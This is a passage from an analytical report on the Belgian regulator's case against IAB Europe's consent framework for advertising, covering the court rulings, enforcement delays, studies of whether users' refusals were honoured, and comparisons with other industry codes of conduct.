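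The complainants' lawyers reply that the TCF was always more than a written standard, because companies that join it must use personal data as its rules require. But under the test, a body that publishes a file format, keeps no register of users and cannot suspend anyone would probably not be a controller. The Market Court also observed that only IAB Europe managed the framework and could correct the faults the authority had found. If IAB Europe had not been responsible, hundreds of companies would have had to answer for a design that none of them could change alone.

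The limit on later uses also removes much of the financial threat. In the outcome AdExchanger described, IAB Europe would have been liable for any misuse of TCF data by any publisher or vendor. After the two judgments, it shares responsibility for creating and sharing the TC String. That is a much smaller liability, though still a large one for a body of its size.

IAB Europe's conduct does not suggest that liability deterred it. On the day of the 2022 decision, it published *APD Ruling Clears Way For Work on Developing TCF* (2022), and in the headline it looked forward to turning the framework into a formal GDPR code of conduct. It released version 2.2 while its appeal was pending and version 2.3 a month after losing it. In May 2025 it said it could quickly make the changes that its limited role as a controller required. This is weak evidence about other bodies, because IAB Europe already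 had a framework that much of its industry depended on, and a body that decides never to start writing a standard leaves no record of that decision.

A more likely effect is that bodies will write weaker standards. Binding rules, a register and the power to suspend helped make IAB Europe a controller, so a cautious trade body could publish voluntary guidance instead and leave enforcement to others. Yet the authority also faulted IAB Europe for enforcing its rules too loosely. A body in its position therefore becomes responsible partly because it can enforce its rules, and then breaks the law if it enforces them badly. Companies have a reason to resist weaker standards, since they join a framework like the TCF partly to be assured that others are following the same rules. The test for who counts as a controller comes from data protection law, so it would not automatically apply to a body that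 writes an AI safety code.

### Who answers for what happens next

Under the two judgments, IAB Europe and the participants are jointly responsible for the TC String, and each company is then responsible for what it does with the data. Suppose that Vendor B, which the reader in the earlier example refused, reads the string and builds a profile of the reader anyway. B has broken the law, but IAB Europe is not responsible for the profile unless someone shows that it influenced B's use of the data. To stop B, a data protection authority has to bring a case against B, and then another against the next vendor that does the same.

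IAB Europe was the only defendant in the Belgian case, and Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* points out that the Market Court did not directly address the exact roles of these other companies. The ruling also narrowed what the authority could demand of IAB Europe. According to Alliance Digitale's *FAQ APD Decision on IAB Europe and TCF* (2024), a trade body's guide updated after the judgment, parts of the correction plan became irrelevant once IAB Europe was no longer responsible for later uses. The Court of Justice left open civil liability under national law, so users might still sue. Hogan Lovells doubts that civil courts could easily handle such claims, given the limitation periods and the hundreds of businesses involved.

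This division is reasonable when a vendor ignores the rules, but it works badly when a vendor follows them and the rules are at fault. The Belgian authority had found users' consent invalid partly because the framework described its purposes in vague or misleading terms. The Market Court confirmed that IAB Europe had no legal basis, but its reasons concern only the TC String. It did not say whether consent given in response to those descriptions could justify what vendors did afterwards. A vendor that relied on such consent was responsible for its own use of the data, even though IAB Europe had written the banner text.

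## Why were the ordered corrections never enforced?

IAB Europe was to have six months to correct the framework after the Belgian authority approved its action plan. The authority approved the plan in January 2023 and suspended the deadline two months later. In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval, so no deadline now applies. The authority itself paused enforcement twice while it waited for judgments on appeals, although no court had suspended the orders of February 2022.

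### The appeal of March 2022

An appeal to the Market Court does not automatically suspend the Belgian authority's decision, as IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, acknowledged in *‘It was surprising’*, an early 2022 interview with Digiday. The decision applied from the day it was published, and IAB Europe had to submit its action plan by 2 April whether or not it appealed. Feehan said the association would ask the court to suspend the decision, but that the request might fail.

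The court never ruled on that request. IAB Europe appealed on 4 March, and on 16 March the court held a hearing to set a timetable for both the request and the main case. IAB Europe then dropped the request (Brussels Court of Appeal, 2022), probably because it was no longer needed. According to IAB Europe's *FAQ* (2025), the authority had promised not to approve the plan until after September 2022, by which time it expected a final judgment.

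IAB Europe submitted the plan on 1 April, a day early, and the authority put it aside. This first pause was sensible. If the authority had approved the plan that spring, hundreds of companies would have started rebuilding their software a few months before a judgment that might have made the work unnecessary.

### The interim judgment of September 2022

The Market Court heard the case on 29 June and issued an interim ruling on 7 September. The Brussels Court of Appeal's *Décision n° 2022/5760 du 7 septembre 2022 concernant IAB EUROPE* (2022) dealt with IAB Europe's eight procedural objections and left the alleged infringements for later. The court rejected six of the objections outright. IAB Europe had argued, for example, that complaints written in English were inadmissible, that the inspectors were biased and that parliament had appointed the Litigation Chamber's members improperly.

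The court partly accepted the other two objections, which concerned the authority's care and reasoning. The complainants had added arguments about the TC String after the inspectors finished their reports, and the Litigation Chamber had adopted them in its decision. The judges could not tell which documents had convinced the Chamber that the string was personal data. They did not require another inspection but held that the Chamber had to base its decision on proven facts. Debusseré and Roex, the complainants' lawyers, quote a passage in which the judges also criticised the authority for presenting itself as the lead authority for Europe without explaining why.

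IAB Europe publicly emphasised the finding that the investigation was poor, while the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) emphasised the procedural arguments that the court had dismissed.

The court then referred the disputes over the TC String and joint control, including control over later uses of the data, to the EU's Court of Justice. The complainants had suggested questions on both points, and the authority had suggested one about the meaning of "controller" in case the court did not rule outright in its favour. IAB Europe, however, told the court that a referral was not strictly necessary.

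While it waited for the answers, the Market Court suspended its own proceedings. It did not suspend the authority's decision, which remained in force.

### The approval of the action plan, and two appeals against it

The Belgian Data Protection Authority's promise to wait had expired, and it told IAB Europe that it would continue examining the plan. On 11 January 2023 it approved every point, which set a deadline of 11 July. It explained that the Market Court had referred its questions without annulling the 2022 decision. It also said it could not discuss the plan's content while court proceedings were pending, so the public could not see which corrections it had accepted.

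The complainants appealed against the approval on 6 February and IAB Europe did so on 10 February, according to the Brussels Court of Appeal (2023), which joined the two cases. The complainants argued that the authority should have involved them in the procedure.

IAB Europe appealed against the approval of its plan even though the authority had accepted all of its proposals. It had written the plan to satisfy orders that assumed the string was personal data and IAB Europe a joint controller, and the Court of Justice was now considering both assumptions. IAB Europe feared that companies would make changes and then have to reverse them, which was a reasonable concern. Its public use of the approval is harder to defend. While asking a court to annul the approval, IAB Europe still said in its FAQ of May 2025 that the approval "confirms the legal functionality" of the framework under the GDPR.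 The authority had said only that the plan was aimed at bringing data use under the framework into compliance.

IAB Europe again asked the court for interim measures. The Litigation Chamber then suspended the six-month period itself, and announced this on 16 March 2023, when 64 of the 181 days had passed. The suspension was to last until the court ruled on the new appeal, which it planned to hear on 31 May.

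On 6 September 2023 the Market Court postponed that ruling too. IAB Europe's *Belgian Market Court Agrees That CJEU Decision is Needed Before Further Assessment* (2023) reports that the court thought the Court of Justice's answers would affect whether the approval was lawful. From then on, both appeals depended on the same answers, and the corrections were on hold until the appeals were decided.

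### What IAB Europe changed anyway

On 16 May 2023, two months after the suspension, IAB Europe released version 2.2 of the framework. It included the parts of the action plan that the association considered least affected by the appeals. The table compares the changes listed in IAB Europe's FAQ with the faults the authority had found.

| Fault found in 2022 | Change in version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Vendors claimed a legitimate interest in profiling and targeted advertising | Vendors may rely only on consent for Purposes 3 to 6, which cover personalised advertising and content |
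| Descriptions of purposes were vague or misleading | Plainer descriptions, with examples, replace the legal text |
| Users learned little about what vendors did with data | Vendors must declare the categories of data they collect, how long they keep data for each purpose and any legitimate interest they claim |
| There were too many vendors to read about | The banner's first screen must give the total number of vendors |
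| Withdrawing consent was harder than giving it | Users must be able to reopen the banner and withdraw consent easily |
| Nobody had a legal basis for recording users' choices | A new "Special Purpose 3" is meant to help participants establish one |

IAB Europe also closed down what remained of the "global scope" feature and introduced new audits and enforcement procedures for participants.

These changes were real but selective, and IAB Europe made them without a deadline. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggests that keeping legitimate interest for non-personalised advertising was a compromise negotiated with the regulators. It is unclear how much negotiation took place. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) noted that IAB Europe had worked on changes in consultation with the authority, but IAB Europe complains that the authority showed no clear willingness to talk after January 2023.

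The FAQ's list omits a technical safeguard against forged TC Strings, the impact assessment and the data protection officer, though IAB Europe may have dealt with the last two separately. In September 2023 the association said that measures following directly from its alleged role as a controller were "set aside for now". One of them was still outstanding in May 2025, when AdExchanger's *The legality of RTB in Europe has been settled* reported that IAB Europe had a few months to add itself to the companies for which banners request consent. IAB Europe had therefore changed the requirements for vendors and consent management platforms but postponed corrections that depended on accepting its own responsibility.

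### Who won in May 2025?

The Court of Justice answered on 7 March 2024, and the Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. The two sides then contradicted each other about what the court had done. IAB Europe announced that it had annulled the 2022 decision. The complainants' lawyers wrote: "The Court did not annul the DPA's decision." (DPA stands for data protection authority.)

In the lawyers' own translation, the operative part of the judgment, which sets out what the court orders, "annuls the Contested Decision only because of the procedural defects" identified in 2022. The two defects it lists are that the authority had "bluntly" found that TC Strings are personal data and had "bluntly" appointed itself lead authority, that is, without adequate reasons in either case.

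The court then corrected both defects. It gave its own reasons for treating the string as personal data. It quoted the authority's inspection report, which the Litigation Chamber could have quoted in 2022, to show that the authority was entitled to lead the case. It rejected IAB Europe's objections on the substance, except on responsibility for the OpenRTB auctions, and confirmed the sanctions that related solely to data use within the TCF. It saw no need to send the case back to the authority.

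The lawyers were therefore wrong to deny outright that the court annulled the decision. Even the Belgian Data Protection Authority wrote that its decision "is annulled for procedural reasons". The lawyers' better argument is that the Dutch words *in zoverre*, "to the extent that", limit the annulment to particular points. IAB Europe was right that the court had annulled the decision, but saying only that is misleading, because the court replaced the decision with its own findings of the same infringements and kept the fine. DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) fairly says that the court "largely upheld" the authority's findings.

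IAB Europe still had reason to be relieved, and Feehan told AdExchanger that its remaining liability was manageable.

The judgment did not restart the six-month period. The action plan remained suspended because the court had not yet ruled on the appeals against its approval. IAB Europe could have voluntarily made the corrections that its narrower role required, as it had with version 2.2, but nobody could yet compel it to.

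### The annulment of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval of the action plan. According to IAB Europe (2026), it did so because the approval required changes that went beyond IAB Europe's responsibility for the TC String, and because the authority had not let IAB Europe comment before approving the plan. The court also rejected the complainants' appeal. Newman (2026) also treated the ruling as a win for the association in *Adtech trade body IAB Europe’s 'action plan' annulled by Belgian court*, a report for the legal news service MLex.

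The approval had existed for almost three years, but its deadline had run for only 64 days. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court told the authority to reassess the plan within the narrower limits and to hear IAB Europe first. The infringements and the fine confirmed in 2025 were not at issue and still stand. But the six-month deadline cannot start until a plan is approved, and neither can the daily penalty for missing it.

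The authority does not seem to have taken a new decision since. *Belgian Market Court voids TCF action plan*, published by the consent software vendor Secure Privacy, found none by late July 2026. The authority's news page still listed nothing about IAB Europe on 24 October 2026. The two sides may be negotiating in private. The authority has named advertising technology as an enforcement priority for 2026 to 2028, but according to Secure Privacy it has only about 90 staff to handle a growing number of complaints and inspections.

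### How much did each cause contribute?

From the decision of 2 February 2022 to the judgment of 14 May 2025, 1,197 days passed:

- 217 days until the Market Court referred its questions;
- 547 days until the Court of Justice answered them;
- 433 days until the Market Court gave its final judgment.

It took another 238 days for the Market Court to annul the approval.

IAB Europe's appeals did not suspend the orders, but they made enforcement risky, since the data protection authority might force through changes that a court would later reject. The GDPR guarantees the right to challenge an authority's binding decisions in court, and the appeals succeeded in part, so they were more than a delaying tactic.

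The Market Court can also re-examine the whole case and substitute its own decision. *Belgian High Court Confirms Full Judicial Review of Supervisory Authority Decisions* (Van Quathem and de France, 2026) reports that the authority tried to narrow such review, but Belgium's High Court rejected its challenge on 15 January 2026. Yet full review helped the authority in the IAB Europe case. A court that could only annul would probably have returned the whole case to the authority in 2025 because of the missing reasons.

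The order's design added to the problem because its six-month deadline depended on a separate approval, which the parties could also appeal. The authority could have avoided this by listing exact corrections and a fixed date in 2022. But it would then have had to redesign a complicated technical system itself, and IAB Europe was better placed to propose workable changes.

The wait for the Court of Justice accounts for 46% of the 1,197 days. It is hard to call that wait a failure, since the questions were new and the answers apply throughout the EU. The 433 days that followed are harder to justify, because the main legal questions had been answered. The parties were still exchanging written arguments in November 2024. At the hearing on 8 January 2025, they had to argue the case again from the beginning because the panel of judges had changed since 2022. The judges planned to rule on 19 March.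 IAB Europe asked in February to reopen the debate, and the judgment came eight weeks late.

The authority's thin reasoning about the TC String deprived it of a formal victory but probably caused little delay, since the Market Court would have needed answers from the Court of Justice anyway. Its errors in approving the corrections did more damage. By January 2023 the authority knew that the Court of Justice would decide whether IAB Europe was responsible for later uses of data, yet it approved corrections that assumed IAB Europe was. A plan limited to the TC String would have avoided that assumption, but it would still have depended on the pending case.

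The failure to hear IAB Europe mattered even though the association had written the plan. By the time of the referral the plan was five months old, and the association could reasonably have asked the authority to reconsider the timing or drop some of the measures. Inviting comments by letter would have taken the authority a few weeks.

The authority also seems to have missed an opportunity after the May 2025 judgment. It apparently left the old approval in place until the court annulled it. If it had heard IAB Europe and approved a narrower plan by the end of June, the six months would have ended around the end of 2025, barring another appeal.

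The suspension spared IAB Europe a potentially large penalty. Suppose the six months had run without interruption from January 2023 and IAB Europe had not complied with the orders before the annulment. At €5,000 a day, the 911 days from 11 July 2023 to 7 January 2026 would have come to €4,555,000, about 18 times the fine and nearly twice the association's 2020 revenue.

IAB Europe would almost certainly have made the corrections before the penalty reached that level, so the calculation mainly shows how strong the pressure would have been without the suspension. Enforcing the deadline would also have been risky for the authority, which would probably have lost the legal basis for the penalty when the court annulled the approval on which it depended. That makes the authority's decision to suspend the deadline easier to understand.

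One reason is that the framework changed versions. The 2022 decision and the 2025 judgment both concern version 2.0. When the Market Court ruled, version 2.2 had been out for two years, and the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the newer version. Feehan could therefore tell AdExchanger that companies using the current framework need not worry about the judgment. That goes too far, because the court did not rule on whether version 2.2 was lawful, as Lewis Silkin notes.

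The authority had already suspended the six-month period, so the new version did not stop it. It is also unfair to treat version 2.2 as an evasion, because the authority had ordered IAB Europe to change the framework, and any correction would have produced a new version. The authority had also argued in court that IAB Europe could not rely on changes made after the 2022 decision, so it too wanted the judges to consider only the old version. That approach makes the next decision harder. IAB Europe wrote its action plan for version 2.0 in April 2022 and has since revised the framework several times, so the authority must now decide which of the corrections still make sense.

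## Were users' choices respected while the case ran?

Users' choices were often not respected. By 2023 most websites that used the TCF recorded refusals correctly, but the framework's rules still let many companies use the data of people who had refused. In 2025 about two thirds of the TCF-based Android apps that researchers tested sent out an advertising identifier after the user had refused everything.

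A refusal can fail in three ways. The rule itself may be unlawful, as when the framework let vendors claim a legitimate interest in profiling people who had refused consent. Participants may ignore a lawful rule, for example by tracking users who have not yet answered the consent banner. Or outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company that receives a refusal obeys it. An AI safety code could fail in the same ways. Rewriting the rules helps only if the rules are at fault. If companies ignore good rules, the code needs enforcement. If nobody can verify compliance, even a determined regulator may not know whom to pursue.

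### Why one study found faults on 54% of websites and another on 2%

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) reports a September 2019 crawl of 22,949 popular European websites. It found TCF banners on 1,426 of them, all using version 1.1 of the framework. On 560 of these sites, in languages the researchers spoke, a person refused consent wherever possible while software read what the site had stored in the browser. The researchers found at least one suspected violation on 304 of the 560 sites (54%).

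Smith, Torres-Agüero and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of GDPR Compliance under the Transparency and Consent Framework*, tested version 2.1 of the framework between 29 May and 12 June 2023. Their crawler, running on servers in the EU, refused consent on 2,230 websites. Of its 8,929 page visits, 1.3% produced a TC String that broke the framework's rules. Morel and colleagues cite the 1.3% as a share of websites, but the share of websites was 2.2% (48 sites).

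The two teams mostly counted different things.

| What the researchers counted | Matte and colleagues, 2019 | Smith and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices already switched to "accept" | 236 of 508 (46.5%) | Not counted |
| No way to refuse | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | Left out of the sample |
| Consent recorded before any choice | 141 of 1,426 (9.9%) | Not counted |
| Consent recorded after a refusal | 27 of 508 (5.3%) | 32 of 2,230 (1.4%) |
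| Legitimate interest claimed for storing or reading information on the device | Not counted | 16 of 2,230 (0.7%) |
| Any fault that the team counted | 304 of 560 (54%) | 48 of 2,230 (2.2%) |

A website could pre-tick the boxes in its banner but correctly save the answer of anyone who unticked them. That site would be among the 54% in the 2019 study, but it would pass the 2023 test, which checked only the consent string.

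Only the figures for consent recorded after a refusal are roughly comparable, and even those were counted differently. Smith's team counted any recorded consent. Matte and colleagues counted a site only if it recorded consent to all five purposes the framework then had. They left out another 34 sites that recorded consent to between one and four purposes, because a company might have been relying on legitimate interest for those purposes.

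The samples were too different to show whether the fall from 5.3% to 1.4% was progress. About 87% of the websites in the 2023 study used one consent management platform, Didomi, which recorded no false consent. All 29 websites that used Ringier Axel Springer Polska's platform did record it. With a different mix of platforms, the overall rate could have been much higher or lower.

A smaller study, *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024), found that only 3 of 150 TCF websites stored consent after a refusal. This suggests that websites had become fairly reliable at recording refusals.

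### What a correctly recorded refusal was worth

In the 2023 study, 2,182 websites followed the framework's rules after the crawler refused consent. On 1,589 of them (72.8%), the TC String still recorded a legitimate interest in using the visitor's data. These websites treated the crawler much as Vendor C treated the reader in the earlier example.

Some of these claims covered uses that the Belgian authority had ruled out in February 2022. Smith and colleagues found that 45.5% of all the websites claimed a legitimate interest in choosing advertisements from a profile, and 70.5% in choosing personalised content. The framework allowed both. A claim in a TC String does not prove that a vendor built or used a profile, but it signalled to every vendor that read the string that the rules permitted it.

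Participants were following an unlawful rule, and changing it largely solved the problem. Companies had until November 2023 to adopt version 2.2, which removed the rule. When Morel and colleagues examined 576 apps in 2025, none recorded a legitimate interest for the forbidden purposes. But the deadline came about 21 months after the Belgian decision, and until then a vendor could profile people who had refused consent without breaking any of the framework's rules.

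Vendors can still rely on legitimate interest for other purposes, such as measuring how well an advertisement performs. In the apps that Morel's team tested, every banner from Google had legitimate interest switched on by default for all vendors. In some apps, a "disagree to all" button refused consent but left legitimate interest unchanged, while in another app an identical-looking button from the same platform switched off both. The researchers argue that several of these purposes also legally require consent. IAB Europe's rules allow legitimate interest for them, and no ruling in the Belgian case settles the question.

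### Apps that sent the identifier anyway

The strongest evidence of participants ignoring a lawful rule comes from phones. Morel and colleagues downloaded 4,482 popular Android apps in early 2025 and confirmed that 576 (12.85%) used the TCF. They ran these apps on an emulated phone (software that imitates a real device) with an EU location. They gave each banner three answers: accept everything, refuse everything, and refuse consent but leave legitimate interest switched on. They intercepted each app's internet traffic and searched it for the phone's advertising identifier.

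In one round of tests, the researchers were able to watch the traffic of 550 apps for 40 seconds each, after the app had already stored the user's answer. The answer made almost no difference to how many apps sent the identifier to an outside company. After the user refused everything, 364 apps (66.2%) sent it, compared with 367 (66.7%) after the user accepted everything.

In another round, the researchers erased the stored answers and watched 513 apps from the moment the banner appeared. Of these, 284 (55.3%) sent the identifier before the user had confirmed any choice. Refusing made a difference in the 20 seconds after the choice, when 28.2% of the apps sent the identifier after a refusal, compared with 42.3% after acceptance. But because many apps had already sent it by then, the gap is smaller when the two periods are combined, at 64.3% with refusal and 67.6% with acceptance.

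These percentages apply only to apps that use the TCF. The 364 apps that sent the identifier after a refusal are about 8% of the 4,482 downloaded. The researchers did not test the traffic of apps without the framework, so the study cannot show whether TCF apps behave better or worse than others. It covers only popular Android apps, and an emulated phone may behave differently from a real one. The researchers may also have missed some transmissions, because they did not search for scrambled versions of the identifier or use the apps beyond the banner.

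Some of this traffic may be innocent, since sending an identifier does not prove that the recipient used it for advertising. But Google's instructions to developers reserve this identifier for advertising and user profiling, and IAB Europe itself classes it as personal data. Morel's team calls the transmissions potential violations, which seems fair. A court would have to look at each app.

The banner's supplier does not fully explain the results. Google supplied the banner in about 90% of the apps, and 62.5% of those apps sent the identifier without consent. The rate was 100% for Easybrain and Outfit7, two developers that run their own consent management platforms, although they had only 23 apps between them. A banner can record a refusal correctly and still have no effect if the developer has not set up the app's advertising software to wait for the answer. Google's documentation makes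 this mistake easier by suggesting that developers set the default consent states to "true".

Websites had a similar problem. Smith and colleagues found 605 websites where the TC String was completely empty after the refusal, meaning no vendor had permission for anything the user could refuse. Even so, 30.8% of these sites set at least one tracking cookie. The true share may be higher, because the database the researchers used to classify cookies lists many as unknown.

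### A signal that nobody can verify

All these researchers watched traffic as it left a browser or a phone. They could see that a company received data, but not what the company did with it. Smith's team notes that it could not detect "fourth parties", the companies that get data from the first recipients rather than from the website. IAB Europe's Vendor Compliance Programme, which monitors live websites, probably has the same limitation.

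A website can respect a refusal by never contacting the advertising company. The company then has no data to misuse, and outsiders can check that no connection was made. Alternatively, the website can contact the company as usual, attach the refusal and trust the company to discard the data. An outsider would have to inspect the company's servers to learn whether it obeyed. The TCF allows this second method, which Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, call a "fundamental design flaw" of online advertising.

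The string is also weak evidence. Kancherla and colleagues point out that it still had no protection against alteration two years after the Belgian authority criticised this. On 4 of the 136 TCF websites where they could withdraw consent, they found a TC String in the network traffic that differed from the one the site's consent software returned. Careless programming can cause such a mismatch as easily as tampering, and the format gives recipients no way to tell which caused it.

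Smith and colleagues found 62 invalid TC Strings, including the plain text "cookie_banner_accepted". The official decoder accepted these strings and reported that they gave consent to several purposes.

The problem was clearest when users withdrew consent. The Belgian authority had complained that vendors might not learn of a withdrawal. Kancherla's team tested this between March and June 2024 by accepting and then withdrawing consent. On 101 of the 136 websites, or 74%, at least one outside company that had received the consent did not receive the withdrawal. On 45 of those 101 sites, none of the companies received it. On 68 of the 101, companies that had not received the withdrawal kept setting cookies.

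Some of these companies may have learned of the withdrawal through automatic notifications inside the page or messages between servers, which the researchers could not intercept. Any company that did not learn of it still holds a TC String recording consent. It could show that string to a regulator as proof, and the regulator would need the user's later string to see that it was out of date.

Accepting cookies on one site can also weaken a refusal on another. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) visited 20,000 popular websites in each of several crawls in July 2024. They accepted banners on the first half of the list, then opened the second half with the collected cookies still in the browser. On about half of the sites in the second group, the browser sent one of these cookies to a tracking company before the visitor had answered the new banner. Rejecting the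 banner and reloading the page stopped only about a quarter of these cookies from being sent.

This study covers banners whether or not they use the TCF. The researchers switched off Firefox's protection against cross-site cookies, so people who leave it on should see less of this. Still, the result shows a gap in any system that asks for consent site by site, because the user's answer applies to only one website while the tracking company recognises the same browser on all of them.

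### The same weakness in California

IAB Tech Lab, which writes the TCF's technical specifications, released a broader standard in 2023 called the Global Privacy Platform. It combines consent signals from several jurisdictions in one string, which can include a TC String. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) measured how the platform works in California, where companies may sell or share personal data until the user opts out.

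Researchers crawled 7,896 popular websites four times between August and November 2025, once without opting out and three times with different opt-out methods. One method was Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells every website that the user opts out. Of 1,092 websites that had adopted the new platform, 515 (47.2%) recorded the opt-out in their string. An earlier study found only 15% in April 2024, so websites may be improving, although the samples differ.

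The signal then mostly failed to reach advertisers. In the crawl without an opt-out, 82.7% of the advertisers never received a consent string from the websites that supported one. This alone is not a violation, because those visits contained no opt-out to pass on. But even when the researchers inserted an opt-out string into every page themselves, half of the 20 advertisers they examined most closely received a string in fewer than 10% of requests.

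Opting out reduced tracking only modestly. Depending on the method, 57% to 64% of the websites loaded fewer tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit. Only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely, and 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more.

Aziz and Wilson could not tell which recipients had private contracts that allow them to keep receiving data after an opt-out. California's law also differs enough from the GDPR that these percentages can't be applied directly to Europe. The comparison is useful mainly because a newer standard under a different law again relies on each advertiser to check for the signal and obey it. About 70% of the advertisers whose scripts ran during two of the crawls never checked for it.

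### What made banners change?

The banners themselves improved during these years. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to replay 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. It covered all kinds of banners, not just those using the TCF. Among the 2,479 sites where a banner was detected throughout, the number with both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%). The study describes these as "reject all" buttons, but it counts a reject option on any screen of the banner, including one that users reach only through a link.

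Banners tended to offer a reject option more often in countries with more active regulators. The researchers compared 23 countries and found that the share of banners with a reject option had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of enforcement cases about cookies and 0.62 with whether guidance had been published, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation cannot show that the regulators caused the change. People in some countries may care more about privacy, which would push both regulators and websites to protect it. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Slovakia reached 42.74% with no recorded cases and no guidance, while Belgium, with 34 cases, was slightly below the average at 31%. Austria did well throughout the period, but its authority didn't publish guidance until 2023.

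The French case is more persuasive because of its timing. On 31 December 2021, the French authority, CNIL, sanctioned Google and Meta for not offering a reject button on the same screen as the accept button. Dimova and colleagues report that 16.08% more French websites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 21.69% by September. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. French websites seem to have responded more to penalties than to guidance, even though guidance had the stronger correlation across countries.

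This evidence has weaknesses. Only 81 French websites had a banner throughout, so each site accounts for more than one percentage point. The Belgian authority issued its decision against IAB Europe in February 2022, and the timing alone does not distinguish its effect from that of the French sanctions. Vincent Toubiana, one of the study's authors, works for CNIL, which does not discredit the data but is relevant when the study credits CNIL with a success.

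The archives also miss many banners. In a manual check of 500 websites, the automated method had captured only 53.2% of the banners people could find. The archived pages came from computers in the United States, where some sites show no banner. These gaps affect the estimated trend less than the estimated level, provided the archives missed similar kinds of banner each year.

Consent management platforms seem to have contributed little to the improvement. The share of banners with a reject option rose similarly on sites with and without a platform, and no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. In 2024 the share was 55.16% for Cookiebot, 49.19% for OneTrust and 13.39% for Cookies Consent, compared with 26.69% for sites without a detected platform. The researchers conclude that website owners drove the change. Platforms' default settings could still matter more than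 this suggests, because the study could not separate them from changes owners made.

The best evidence for the role of website owners comes from a campaign by noyb, an Austrian privacy group. In May 2021, noyb contacted more than 500 websites that used OneTrust's consent platform and threatened formal complaints. By August, 42% of them had fixed the problems noyb raised. The platform was the same before and after, so the threat to the owners is the more likely explanation.

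European law also seems to reduce tracking, despite the failures. Yu and colleagues visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and counted 50.5% fewer connections to trackers on visits from Germany and Spain than on visits from the eight countries outside the EU. They did not isolate the effect of the TCF.

Regulators had an easier task in the French and Austrian campaigns than they have with the TC String. Anyone who opens a website can see whether it has a reject button, and the owner can add one in an afternoon. Morel's team had to decrypt an app's traffic to find out whether it sends an identifier after a refusal, and even then could not follow the identifier beyond the first recipient.

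## Have other industry-written codes done better?

Some have, and the usual example is the American nuclear industry's. The advertising framework's failure alone proves little about industry-written codes, but four others offer useful contrasts: an EU code for cloud computing, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the nuclear industry's inspection body and the EU's code on disinformation. They differ in who checks the companies and in what a company loses by breaking the rules. These well-known cases were picked for those differences, so they cannot show how often such codes succeed.

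### The approval IAB Europe never obtained

Under Article 40 of the GDPR, a trade body may write a code of conduct explaining how the law applies in its sector and submit it to a data protection authority. If the code covers several countries, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, gives an opinion before the authority decides. Article 41 covers enforcement by a monitoring body, which a code for private companies must have. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *NL accreditation requirements for GDPR code of conduct monitoring bodies* (2021), this body must be impartial, know the subject and be accredited by the authority.

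When setting a fine, an authority must consider whether a company follows an approved code, though following one does not prove that the company obeys the law. The Belgian Data Protection Authority therefore mentioned IAB Europe's lapsed talks about a code when it fined the association. The talks took place while the case was pending, and IAB Europe never explained why it dropped them. It may have had an innocent reason, since the talks lapsed in June 2020, just as the inspectors were finishing their report, and that was an awkward time to ask the same authority for approval.

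Approval would have required someone to examine the framework's legal bases before endorsing them. But it would not have come in time for May 2018, and few industries have obtained it since. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts two approved EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. Businesses told the Commission that the requirements, including an accredited monitor, were burdensome and that authorities showed too little interest.

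### A cloud code with a separate monitor

The Belgian authority was willing to approve industry codes. In May 2021, three weeks before the hearing in the IAB Europe case, it approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. Its announcement, *The BE DPA approves its first European code of conduct*, described the code as the first transnational one approved under the GDPR. Companies that sell storage, software or computing power over the internet can declare individual services "adherent" to it.

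The monitor is SCOPE Europe, a Brussels company whose main shareholder is a German non-profit association. It applied for accreditation in August 2020, two months after IAB Europe's contacts lapsed, and received it nine months later. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 06/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) describes how SCOPE Europe protects its independence. Companies that follow the code may not own shares in it. Its employees may refuse instructions that would improperly influence a decision, and nobody may assess a former employer for three years. The companies it monitors pay its fees, but the fees come from a fixed price list, and the companies cannot pressure it by cancelling at short notice.

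SCOPE Europe examines each service before adding it to a public register, then checks a random sample of the requirements at least once a year. It may also review the service again after a complaint, a critical news report or an anonymous tip. Much of this work relies on documents from the company. According to JD Supra's *What You Should Know About the EU Cloud*, the code's three levels of compliance depend on how much evidence a company submits. In a verification report on Salesforce, SCOPE Europe (2026) writes that each provider first assesses itself, and that the monitor asks for independent reports if the information looks inconsistent or false. SCOPE Europe can inspect the company's premises if milder measures fail to end an infringement.

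A separate complaints committee chooses the sanction. It can issue a private reprimand, publish the breach with its reasons, or withdraw the verification of one or all of the company's services, temporarily or permanently. It can also remove the company from the code's general assembly, but it cannot impose fines. These penalties are not obviously harsher than the TCF's, which included suspension, but the committee can publish a breach or withdraw a verification without waiting for a fourth offence.

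How often it does so is unclear. Anyone can complain anonymously and for free, although the EU Cloud CoC's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits complaints to breaches of the code by registered services. SCOPE Europe must tell the Belgian authority every year how many complaints it received and summarise its decisions, so the figures should exist. Yet SCOPE Europe's *Reflecting on 3 Years as an Accredited Monitoring Body* (2024) gives no numbers for complaints, failed assessments or sanctions. Its review of the following year, *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* (2025), reports more than 1,750 adherent services, which measures the code's popularity. Without figures for complaints, failed assessments and sanctions, an outsider cannot tell whether members are following the code carefully or the monitor is being lenient.

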